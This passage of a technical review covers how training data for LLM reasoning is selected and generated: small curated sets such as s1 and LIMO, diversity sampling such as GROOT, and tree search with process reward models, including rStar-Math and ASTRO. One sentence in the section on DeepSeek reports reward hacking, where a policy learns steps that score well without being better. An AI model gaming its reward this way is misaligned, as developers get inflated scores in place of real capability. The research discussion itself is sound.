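| The s1 selection (1,000) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| The whole pool (59,000) | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the selection matched training on the whole pool and took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394. However, the whole pool's confidence interval on AIME runs from 13 points worse than the selection to 20 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from more data. The evidence that the selection beats a thousand random examples is weaker. The gap on AIME is four problems out of 30, in a single run, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond include zero. The set spread evenly over fields did clearly worse on AIME, perhaps because it contained less competition mathematics.

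In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from tens of millions of problems. They dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems on which stronger models, including R1, also had low success rates. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems and selected a correct, well-organised solution with frequent self-checks for each. Training on these solutions raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same student reached 50.2% after training on the 114,000 examples of an early OpenThoughts dataset.

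Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty directly. They had R1 solve 500 easy problems from MATH, 500 harder ones from MATH and 500 from past AIME papers, then trained a student on each set of solutions. The student trained on AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on the easy set. Some of that gap may come from training on the same kind of problem as the test. But the AIME-trained student also did best on MATH-500, with 91.2%, which suggests a more general benefit. As in the OpenThoughts experiments, the harder problems also had longer traces.

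Both groups explain their results by arguing that modern models have already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so a few examples only have to show them how to use it. Ye and colleagues supported this by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH-500. Du and colleagues' experiment with 50 traces also fits this explanation, since their 32-billion-parameter student improved but the smaller ones did not.

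A thousand examples can therefore be enough to train a strong student well, but larger datasets have produced better results. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 when they extended its thinking by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. Guha and colleagues found that average scores rose as they enlarged their dataset from 316 examples to 31,600. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for LIMO, which used a student more than four times as large.

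These comparisons are loose because the teachers and test settings differ. Guha and colleagues removed some of these differences by fine-tuning their own 7-billion-parameter student on LIMO and on s1.1, a version of the s1 data with R1's traces. Both sets gave lower scores than the full OpenThoughts data on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. LIMO's win over a set of 114,000 examples shows that careful selection can outweigh a hundredfold difference in size. But these results don't suggest that a developer with a million good examples should discard most of them, except to save computing.

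### Selecting traces by their opening tokens

Selection can itself be expensive when a strong model has to rate or answer every candidate. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, score only the opening of each trace, using the student's own loss:

1. To find hard problems, they add random noise to the student's weights until its loss on the first 100 tokens is two to three times the normal value. A trace usually restates the problem in these tokens. They split the traces from each source into two groups by this loss and discard the group with the lower average.
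2. To find varied traces, they make several more altered copies of the student. These copies move its weights in the direction that fine-tuning would take them, and beyond. They measure each trace's loss on its first 1,000 tokens under every copy, group traces with similar results, and take four from each group, preferring those whose loss rises most.

The method adds noise because an undisturbed model can have a low loss even on hard examples, such as those it has memorised. Jin and colleagues found that the loss under noise tracked another model's difficulty ratings better than response length did. Length, which both s1 and OpenThoughts relied on, may therefore be a weaker guide to difficulty.

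The second step assumes that traces with similar losses would change the student in similar ways during training, so that choosing from different groups avoids repetition. Jin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the training gradients of two such traces can differ along the fine-tuning direction. But the limit stays well above zero even when the losses are identical, so the support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

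One study selected 1,000 examples from 23,493 medical questions and measured average accuracy on ten medical tests. Its method beat the next-best one by 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 1.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the Qwen student, the full method reached 57.7%. Dropping the preference for traces whose loss rises most lowered this to 56.5%, and dropping the grouping as well lowered it to 55.3%. With every component removed, accuracy was 54.1%. Difficulty and variety each seem to add only a point or two.

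The method processed 91% fewer tokens than the alternatives when selecting from a set of mathematics traces. That figure excludes the training of the model used to find the direction of fine-tuning. In the main medical experiment, Jin and colleagues used a model already trained on the entire dataset, and results were worse when they substituted one with much less training. The savings are therefore most convincing when a suitable fine-tuned model already exists.

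### Asking for approaches before solutions

These methods all choose among existing problems or traces. Getting different strategies for the same problem requires changing how the model samples. Raising the temperature changes individual tokens but often leaves the approach the same.

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes an unusually simple alternative, which adds a few vectors of random numbers to the model's input and draws new ones for every attempt. With $L$ random vectors and $n$ ordinary tokens, the share of a model component's attention that falls on the random vectors is

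$$w = \frac{L}{L + n e^{g}},$$

where $e^{g}$ is the average attention on an ordinary token divided by the average attention on a random vector. As the text grows, $n$ increases and $w$ usually falls. The noise therefore sends attempts in different directions at the start and then fades, which lets the model carry on normally. Sampling this way produced correct solutions to more hard problems, and training on those solutions improved the student even without random vectors at test time.

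Gurung and colleagues prompt directly for what they call strategic diversity, meaning substantial differences in how solutions approach a problem. They separate choosing an approach from carrying it out. The student model first lists several of its own approaches without solving the problem. It then receives the problem again with one of the approaches as a hidden instruction, and writes a full solution as if it had thought of the approach itself. An automatic filter discards solutions that mention the instruction.

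Verbalized Sampling and GROOT are two ways of carrying out the first stage, in which the model proposes approaches to a problem. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists approaches, each with an estimated probability, but they need not differ in any important way. In GROOT, the model draws up a tree of decisions. For a programming problem, the first branch might be the choice of algorithm and the next the choice of data structure. The model then picks several different paths from root to leaf. Any two paths split at some point, so the resulting approaches differ in at least one decision that the model considered important.

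Gurung and colleagues tried both on the hard programming problems described earlier, of which there were 1,833. With four attempts per problem, ordinary sampling solved 42 of them and GROOT solved 155. These are the model's scores on hard problems from the two other benchmarks, before and after training:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
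| Correct traces from 64 independent samples | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| The same, at a temperature of 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Correct traces from 4 GROOT samples | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct traces from 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Only incorrect traces from GROOT | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Only incorrect traces from Verbalized Sampling | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

GROOT's advantage can't come from solving more training problems. Drawing 64 independent samples at a temperature of 1.5 solved 379 of them, more than twice as many as GROOT, but led to a much weaker student.

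Testing on problems that one model fails favours any student that tends to solve problems differently from that model. But the improvement also appeared when Gurung and colleagues sorted problems by the benchmarks' own difficulty labels. It came mostly on medium and hard problems. No training method made much difference on the very hardest ones.

The most surprising result is that a student trained only on GROOT's incorrect traces had a pass@8 of 5.0%, more than twice that of the best student trained on correct independent samples. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers can teach nearly as well as correct ones. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since GROOT's four attempts at 1,833 problems produced at most 620 correct traces and possibly more than 6,000 incorrect ones. A fairer comparison would be with a student trained on incorrect traces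 from ordinary sampling, which the main results don't include.

Gurung and colleagues did match the amounts of data in a second task, where the model plans the next passage of a story. A plan succeeds if it makes the real passage sufficiently easier to predict. At least one of eight new plans succeeded for 6.8% of passages after training on the best plans from ordinary sampling, 7.5% after training on GROOT's worst plans, and 10.6% after training on GROOT's best plans. In this fairer test, training on GROOT's bad but varied plans was only slightly better than training on the best ordinary ones, and choosing GROOT's good plans helped considerably.

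A student trained on its own solutions from Verbalized Sampling reached a pass@8 of 10.6%, compared with 4.5% for a student trained on solutions from a much larger teacher. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model, wrote four independent solutions to each programming problem. Both students had the same longer output limit.

Gurung and colleagues also found that taking more samples per problem brought little further improvement, with either independent or strategic sampling. They present this as a disagreement with Guha and colleagues, but in OpenThoughts a strong teacher answered questions for a weaker student, so extra answers were likely to contain something new to learn. In Gurung and colleagues' experiment, the student sampled from itself on problems it nearly always failed, and samples after the first few may not have contained any new good approaches.

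## Tree search for solutions and for scores on single steps

Rejection sampling starts every sample from the beginning of the problem and discards the whole solution if it fails, even if the first six steps were good and only the seventh was bad. Tree search keeps partial solutions and tries several continuations of each. Comparing these continuations also gives information about single steps, which an outcome check on whole traces cannot provide.

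### The tree and the four moves

In a search tree for reasoning, the root is the problem, each edge is a reasoning step, and each leaf is a final answer. Each node in between is a partial solution, made up of the problem and all the steps leading to that node. For the fence problem, one edge from the root could be "60 ÷ 5 = 12, so there are 12 gaps" and another could be "60 ÷ 5 = 12, so there are 12 posts".

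Such a tree is far too big to explore in full. With 8 possible steps at each node and solutions 16 steps long, there are 8¹⁶ paths, or about 280 trillion. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from the Go program AlphaGo, grows only the parts that look worth the effort. It repeats four moves:

1. Selection: start at the root and follow the steps with the best scores down to a node where the tree can still grow.
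2. Expansion: have the language model write one or more new steps from that node.
3. Rollout: complete the partial solution through to a final answer and check it. Some systems replace the rollout with an estimate from a trained model.
4. Backup: pass the result back up the path. Every node on it gains a visit, and its value becomes the average result of the rollouts that went through it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, give the standard selection rule before proposing a change to it. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the search picks the step with the highest

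$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the step's value, $n$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the node it starts from. The square root is a bonus for steps that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its size.

Suppose a node has had 16 visits. Step A received 12 of them and has a value of 0.75, because 9 of the 12 rollouts reached the right answer. Step B received the other 4 and has a value of 0.50. With $c = 1$, A scores $0.75 + \sqrt{2.77/12} = 1.23$ and B scores $0.50 + \sqrt{2.77/4} = 1.33$, so the search tries B next even though A has done better so far. If that rollout fails, B drops to 1.15 and the search returns to A. If it succeeds, B rises to 1.35 and gets another visit. With $c$ below about 0.7, the search would have picked A instead of B for the 17th visit.

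### Solutions and step labels

One product of the search is a set of correct solutions, including some to problems that plain sampling rarely solves. In principle, search can need far fewer steps than sampling. If a solution needs four steps and the model gets each of them right 30% of the time, 0.8% of independent samples will be correct, so finding one takes about 123 samples on average, or nearly 500 steps. If a perfect scorer checked each step as soon as the model wrote it, the model could retry that step alone and would need about 13 steps on average. With a scorer no better than chance, the search would have no advantage over sampling and would use more compute.

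Tree search also produces a value for each step it visits. These values can be used as labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores the individual steps of a trace. The PRM can then guide the next search. Earlier PRMs relied on step labels written by people, which are slow and expensive to collect.

Search is easier when producing training data than when answering a user's question, because a developer who already knows the correct answers can score every leaf reliably. Only the values of the intermediate steps are then uncertain.

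### Estimating a step's value from rollouts

The simplest way to value a step is to complete the solution several times from that point and count how often the answer is right. For a partial solution $s$ and $K$ completions,

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\text{number of completions with the right answer}}{K}.$$

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labeled steps automatically and reported that its labels correlated strongly with human ones. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) used a yes-or-no version of these labels, which counts a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. OmegaPRM (2024) collected step labels with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In a tree, each rollout updates every step on its path, so one completion contributes to several labels.

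With few rollouts, these labels are noisy. If the model finishes correctly from some step half the time, an estimate from 8 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.18. The yes-or-no label is also lenient. If a step leads to the right answer only 10% of the time, there is still a 57% chance that at least one of 8 rollouts will succeed.

More rollouts reduce the noise, but the value still measures how often a particular model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is true. If three out of four rollouts recover from the false "12 posts" step, as the long fence trace does, that step gets a value of 0.75. The better a model is at correcting itself, the less the value indicates whether the step is true. Such labels should therefore suit models that write short solutions better than models that write long chains of thought.

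*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also discusses wrong steps that get too high a value because the solution reaches the right answer by luck. On hard problems, a good step gets a value of zero if the model never manages to finish the solution.

### Improving the scorer and the model together

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues built a self-training loop around both products of the search. A policy, the model that writes the steps, works with a value model that scores partial solutions. The value they want the scorer to predict starts at $v_0 = 0$ and changes with each step:

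$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} + \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}\,(1 - 2e_k),\ 0\right).$$

Here $e_k$ is 0 if step $k$ is right and 1 if it is wrong, and $m_k$ is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the correct answer. In a three-step solution with no mistakes, the value rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. If the second step is wrong and leaves the solution still two steps from the answer, the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The value depends on both the solution's progress and whether its steps are right.

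The first value model learned partly from 11,554 science questions with correct worked solutions. To get examples of bad steps, the team had a weak model continue these solutions and assumed that whatever it wrote was wrong. The loop then ran as follows:

1. The policy and the value model search for solutions to a set of mathematics problems.
2. The team removes unfinished branches, keeps the solutions with correct answers, and fine-tunes the policy on them.
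3. It works out values for the steps on and near the correct paths, and trains the value model on these.
4. The improved pair starts the next search.

The comparison was with ReST-EM, the sampling loop from Singh and colleagues. Both methods ran for two rounds on three models:

| Starting model | MATH before training | MATH after ReST-EM | MATH after search | Three-test average after ReST-EM | Three-test average after search |
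|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8% | 33.5% | 34.3% | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 29.3% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2% | 25.9% | 23.9% | 33.3% | 35.9% |

Search scored 2 to 3 points higher on average, but most of that gap comes from GPQA Diamond and a set of hard Chinese exam questions, both small tests. On MATH, which tests the subject the models were trained on, search was slightly ahead for two models and behind for the third. Two of the three models also finished below their starting score. LLaMA's large improvement came mostly from learning to answer in the expected way, since the untrained model already scored 30.0% when its prompt included a few worked examples.

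### Steps that come with code

*rStar-Math*, from Microsoft Research Asia, applied search to 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Most of the problems came from public collections. Guan and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new competition problems, and kept those for which at least 3 of GPT-4's 10 solutions agreed.

The policy writes each step as a sentence in a Python comment, followed by code that carries it out. A program runs this code together with the code from all earlier steps, and the search drops the step if the code fails to run. Steps based on wrong ideas can still pass. For example, a line that divides 60 by 5 and stores the result as the number of posts runs without an error, even if that is the wrong way to count the posts.

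In the standard setting, the policy generates 8 candidates for each step, solutions have at most 16 steps, and each problem gets 16 rollouts. A right answer adds 1 to the total for every step on its path, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. The exploration constant is 2, which on this wider scale has the same effect as $c = 1$ in the example with steps A and B. From the correct solutions to each problem, Guan and colleagues keep the two whose steps have the highest average value. They train the student on each solution's path from root to leaf, without the abandoned branches.

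Their scorer is a process preference model. Guan and colleagues argue that step values are too noisy to be exact training targets but good enough to separate better steps from worse ones. At each point in a solution, they take the two candidates with the highest values and the two with the lowest, provided that the former led to a right answer and the latter to a wrong one. The scorer then learns to lower

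$$-\log \sigma\big(f(\text{better step}) - f(\text{worse step})\big),$$

where $f$ is its score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. The evidence for this design is modest. With the same policy, searches guided by the preference model solved 89.4% of MATH problems, compared with 88.2% for a scorer trained on the values themselves. On AIME 2024, the difference was a single problem.

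The whole process ran for four rounds. The later columns show how the fine-tuned policy did on its own, with no search at test time:

| Round | Problems with a correct solution | Olympiad-level problems with a correct solution | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 16.7% |
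| 4 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 26.7% |

In the first round, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model, generated the solutions used to train the 7-billion-parameter policy. The larger model scored 75.3% on MATH, which the policy surpassed only in round 3. The policy generated its own training data from round 2 onwards, and the preference model guided the search from round 3. Each round started fine-tuning from the original base model, as in ReST-EM.

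Part of the jump in round 4 came from more searching. Problems still unsolved after 16 rollouts received another 64, and up to 128 if necessary, along with searches from new random seeds. Guan and colleagues looked at 20 of the problems still unsolved after that and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them. The first round took about two weeks on 80 H100 chips. Rounds 2 and 3 took three days each on 60 A100s, and round 4 took a week.

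To compare search with sampling, the team trained the same base model on different sets of solutions. The round 3 policy wrote all of them, and each set contained two correct solutions per problem:

| How the solutions were found | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | College Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 72.4% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| Best of 32 samples, ranked by a trained scorer of whole solutions | 73.4% | 13.3% | 44.7% | 50.8% |
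| Tree search | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% | 52.5% |

This is the best evidence that searched solutions can make better training data. The gap of 5 points on MATH is substantial, and the other tests show gaps in the same direction, although the one on AIME is only four problems. But the search had a step scorer, ran the code at every step and spent many extra rollouts on hard problems, so its dataset probably included more of those problems. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each of these differences.

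The better-known results from *rStar-Math*, 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME 2024, also rely on search at test time. The model generates 64 solutions and the preference model picks one, so these scores reflect the combined system more than its training data.

Training only on the best paths leaves most of the tree unused. AlphaLLM-CPL, the method in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), also uses failed branches. It trains the model on pairs of complete solutions, and on pairs of steps that branch from the same node and differ in value by more than a set margin. Training makes the better member of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Together with an initial round of fine-tuning on the best solutions found by search, this raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score on part of MATH from 28.2% to 33.1%.

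### Why DeepSeek abandoned search

DeepSeek tried both MCTS and process reward models early in the development of R1, and gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons in DeepSeek's report. The trouble with search was as follows:

- The space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess positions. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but such a limit can leave the model stuck with the best of a poor set of options.
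- The search depends on a value model that judges partial solutions, and a good one is hard to train. Without it, the model cannot keep improving by learning from its own searches.

Process reward models had further problems. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to decide whether it is correct. A trained scorer can also lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write steps that score well without being better. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining the scorer to keep up with the policy would take a lot of compute and complicate the whole process.

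Reinforcement learning with rule-based checks on the answer and format was much simpler than tree search, and it raised R1-Zero's pass rate on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems in single attempts, about twice as many as the *rStar-Math* policy of the same size and slightly more than that policy solved with search. R1 is a far stronger teacher than any Guan and colleagues had available, so these results don't directly compare search with sampling, but they help explain why many developers lost interest in tree search.

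DeepSeek objected to using search for training. But the same report suggests that majority voting or MCTS could complement R1's long reasoning at test time, since voting among several answers raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

Researchers who still use search have responded mainly by changing parts of the method. *rStar-Math*, which appeared in the same month as R1, searches over whole steps rather than tokens and stays within mathematics, where code and answer keys provide reliable checks. This weakens DeepSeek's first objection but helps little with general reasoning. *DeepSearch* (2025), which builds MCTS into reinforcement learning, makes every node 256 tokens long, so it doesn't need to define a step. A solution can have up to about 64 nodes. Longer nodes, of 512 or 1,024 tokens, made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct path.

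Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to the visit counts. In chess, a move is always the same branch, but a language model can word one idea in many ways, and each wording becomes a new branch with its own count. In one of their trees, the search had visited a substitution argument 8 times. A rewording of that argument and a different approach had one visit each, so the standard rule gave them the same bonus. They prove for a simplified setting that if every inferior option appears in $m$ equivalent wordings, the loss from exploring grows by a factor of $m$ in the long run.

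Their remedy, LPC-MCTS, estimates how familiar a step is from the model's internal representation of the text. Each time a representation occurs, the method pairs it with a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the list. The network can memorise the signs for a representation it has seen once, but after many occurrences with different signs, its best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average squared output is about $1/n$ after $n$ occurrences, so a small output indicates a familiar step. Similar representations produce similar outputs, which lets related branches share a count, though the sharing is fairly weak in practice. Sixteen updates on one branch raised the estimated counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5% and lowered those of different approaches by 3.2%.

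### Search and sampling at equal compute

A fair comparison has to include the cost of the scorer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, propose a simple estimate of the computing used on a problem:

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}.$$

$P$ is a model's number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and the last term covers checks such as running code. If the policy and the scorer are the same size, as in *rStar-Math*, reading a token with the scorer takes about as much compute as writing it. A comparison that counts only written tokens can therefore miss up to half of the compute that search uses. Wei and colleagues say that results are hard to compare across papers because papers count compute differently.

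The training comparison in *rStar-Math* did not give tree search and plain sampling equal compute. Sixteen rollouts with 8 candidates each can produce up to 128 versions of a step at each level of the tree, while 32 complete samples produce 32. In round 4, the search used 16 candidates, which doubled the limit, and additional rollouts raised it further. The true numbers are lower because rollouts share parts of the tree, but the search probably still had a much larger budget. Plain sampling would also have solved more of the hard problems with a larger budget.

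Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues did match the number of tokens, though for answering test questions rather than producing training data. After further rounds of training the value model, their search reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for majority voting among independent samples. With the value model from the first round, search did not consistently beat voting, so the advantage depended on the scorer, as the four-step example suggests it should.

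*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes MCTS as more accurate than picking the best of several samples, but slower. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that on grade-school problems, the accuracy of a standard search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero levelled off and then fell as the token budget grew. A version that divided the budget differently kept improving.

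According to Wei and colleagues, search helps most where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Papers in these areas routinely report gains of 10 to 40% over a model's single most likely answer, though that baseline uses far less computing. Search tends to waste computation on easy problems. It can also make results worse when the scorer is unreliable, because a longer search has more chances to find a wrong solution that scores well.

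Zhang, Zhou and colleagues saw such harm in one of their tests. With no answer key at test time, their search rewarded whichever final answer was most common among the leaves so far. This lowered the average score on five mathematics competitions from 30.5% to 27.4% for a version of Qwen3-4B that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

The same paper offers the most direct recent evidence on what search adds to training, although it uses reinforcement learning rather than a fixed set of traces. The baseline, DAPO, learns from groups of independent attempts. Two variants encourage exploration without a tree, one by favouring uncertain tokens and the other, MERCI, by rewarding unfamiliar reasoning. After training, every model answered the five competitions without search:

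| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DAPO, favouring uncertain tokens | 23.9% | 53.4% |
| DAPO with MERCI | 23.5% | 53.8% |
| MCTS with ordinary visit counts | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| LPC-MCTS | 24.3% | 54.0% |

Ordinary tree search improved on plain DAPO by about one point. Better counts added one or two more, but the best method without a tree came within 0.3 points of LPC-MCTS on both models. Search at test time helped much more, and the LPC-MCTS models reached 32.8% and 66.5% with it. However, each searched answer took more compute than a single sample, and the comparison does not include majority voting with the same number of tokens.

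## Writing a search, with its dead ends, as one long trace

Guan and colleagues trained their student on the path from the root of each tree to a correct leaf, and left out the branches that failed. Another option is to train on a written record of the whole search, in the order it happened, including the failures. The student then learns to carry out the search in its own output, without an outside program to keep track of the branches.

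### One small tree, written two ways

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines a few numbers by arithmetic, using each of them once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a tiny case with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The best path has two steps:

```
2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
    5 + 5 = 10. Solved.
```

A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, takes longer to get there:

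```
2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10
    3 + 10 = 13. No.
    10 − 3 = 7. No.
Back to 2, 3 and 5.
2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6
    5 + 6 = 11. No.
    6 − 5 = 1. No.
Back to 2, 3 and 5.
2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
    5 + 5 = 10. Solved.
```

A student trained on the best path has to start with 2 + 3, but the text doesn't show why that is better than 2 × 5. To choose correctly, it must work out where each opening leads before it writes anything. A student trained on the search can take easier steps, trying an operation, comparing the result with the target and going back. But six of the eight operations in the search are dead ends, and the student learns to write those too.

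### Stream of Search

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of training on 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers each. Twelve simple search programs generated the search traces, using rules of thumb such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target. Only 57% of these traces reached the target, whereas the best-path dataset had a correct solution to every problem. The team trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on each dataset, for the same number of training steps.

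On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on best paths solved 25.73%, even though 43% of the training searches failed. Part of the search model's advantage comes from having more chances, since it could try many branches within its limit of 4,096 tokens while the other model gave one short answer. A fairer test would have let the best-path model sample answers until it had written as many tokens.

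The search model then improved by training on its own successes. Three rounds of the STaR loop added about 5 points, and a reinforcement-learning method added about 6. The improved models solved roughly 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve. They also made fewer arithmetic mistakes and visited fewer states before reaching a solution.

Serialised searches quickly get long. With five numbers instead of four, a trace can reach 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) tackles wasted effort by editing the model's own search. It replaces one explored step with a step from a known solution, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. If the model then misses the next step of the solution, the procedure repeats.

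A later study of Countdown and Sudoku, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), was less favourable. It found that training on detailed backtracking traces can limit a model to the search strategy in those traces and make its output needlessly wordy. But reinforcement learning improved such models considerably and led them to new, more efficient strategies.

### Journey learning

A short program can search Countdown, but no comparable program exists for mathematics problems in general, so a language model has to propose the steps. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *O1 Replication Journey*, in the weeks after OpenAI announced o1. They studied the eight example traces OpenAI had published and took words like "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking. They called training on direct solutions "shortcut learning" and training on the whole exploration "journey learning".

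The O1 Replication Journey project tried four ways of producing traces that include dead ends: searching a tree with a step scorer, letting a model choose when to continue or go back, having one model criticise another's work, and asking people to write down their full thinking. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes the tree version, which selects a route that includes wrong or unpromising steps and ends at the correct answer. Since the tree contains no reflection, a language model then reads the earlier steps and identifies the mistake.

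With 327 training examples, journey learning beat shortcut learning on MATH-500 by 8.4 points for one version of DeepSeekMath-7B and by 8.0 for another. This early result was encouraging, but one test and a few hundred examples are weak evidence for what the team called a new paradigm.

### ASTRO: from tree to prose

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, worked on a much larger scale with Meta's Llama 3 models, which showed little backtracking of their own. They built each trace in four steps:

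1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct explores a problem with MCTS, writing 8 candidate steps at a time and valuing each with 16 rollouts.
2. A program picks one correct leaf whose solution the model itself rates highly, and up to two leaves with different wrong answers.
3. It joins the paths to these leaves. After a wrong answer, the trace returns to the last step that the two paths share, and it always finishes at the correct leaf.
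4. The model rewrites the steps as continuous prose. At each return the trace gets a fixed phrase of doubt, followed by a sentence that goes back to an earlier step or starts again.

The same phrase of doubt also appears after good steps, followed by a remark that the solution seems correct so far. Without these cases, the student model could learn to backtrack after every check.

Kim and colleagues obtained 36,100 training traces from 20,700 trees, and most of the traces include backtracking. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these traces and then applied reinforcement learning. They also trained a control model on the same number of direct solutions from the same trees, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The table below includes AMC 2023, a competition easier than AIME.

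| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| Direct solutions | 65.8% | 45.2% | 16.7% |
| Traces with backtracking | 69.6% | 51.9% | 13.3% |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 60.5% | 27.1% |
| Traces with backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 16.3% rather than 13.3% for AIME, which would make the two fine-tuned models about equal there. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on dead ends scores 2 to 4 points higher than the one trained without them. That is a real advantage if it holds up, but it is smaller than the 14 points that reinforcement learning added to the latter model's MATH-500 score.

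Kim and colleagues also report that the model's test scores and number of backtracks rose together during reinforcement learning, with correlations above 0.8. Since both rise as training goes on, these correlations are weak evidence that backtracking caused the improvement.

### Where the trace should go back to

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their Llama 3.1 base models on constructed backtracking traces before reinforcement learning, a step they call a warm start. The base models produced hardly any meaningful backtracking, so reinforcement learning would have had little to strengthen.

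To make the examples, they ran a beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial solutions at each stage, and estimated the success rate from each node with rollouts. They then compared three kinds of training data, adjusting for the number of tokens:

- direct correct solutions;
- an arbitrary wrong solution stitched to a correct one;
- a wrong solution that returns to one of its own earlier steps with a high estimated success rate, and continues correctly from there.

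For the fence problem, a stitched trace might add 60 and 5 to get 65 posts, then give a complete, correct solution unrelated to that attempt. A trace of the last kind would find the 12 gaps, wrongly conclude that there are 12 posts, then go back to the 12 gaps and add one.

Of the three kinds of trace, those that returned to a promising step had the lowest training loss. Qu and colleagues conclude that the student could learn them without memorising. This makes sense, because the correction builds on work already in the text. But the experiment measured only training loss, and text that continues from a familiar step is easier to predict whether or not the student learns more from it.

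### Trajectory Fusion

Trajectory Fusion, the method by which Deng and colleagues join wrong attempts to a correct one, is also a form of stitching, but it needs no tree. They draw 16 samples per problem and set the number of wrong attempts to include at

$$k = \min(k_{\max},\ \alpha\, r\, u),$$

converted to a whole number. Here $r$ is the share of samples that are wrong, $u$ is the number of different wrong answers, and $\alpha$ and $k_{\max}$ are settings. With $\alpha = 1$, a problem with 8 wrong samples spread over four wrong answers would get two failed attempts. If every sample is correct, $k$ is zero and the example is the same as in RFT. Problems with no correct sample drop out.

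The method takes the most common wrong answers first and uses the shortest attempt that led to each. The student trains on the whole combined trace with the ordinary loss.

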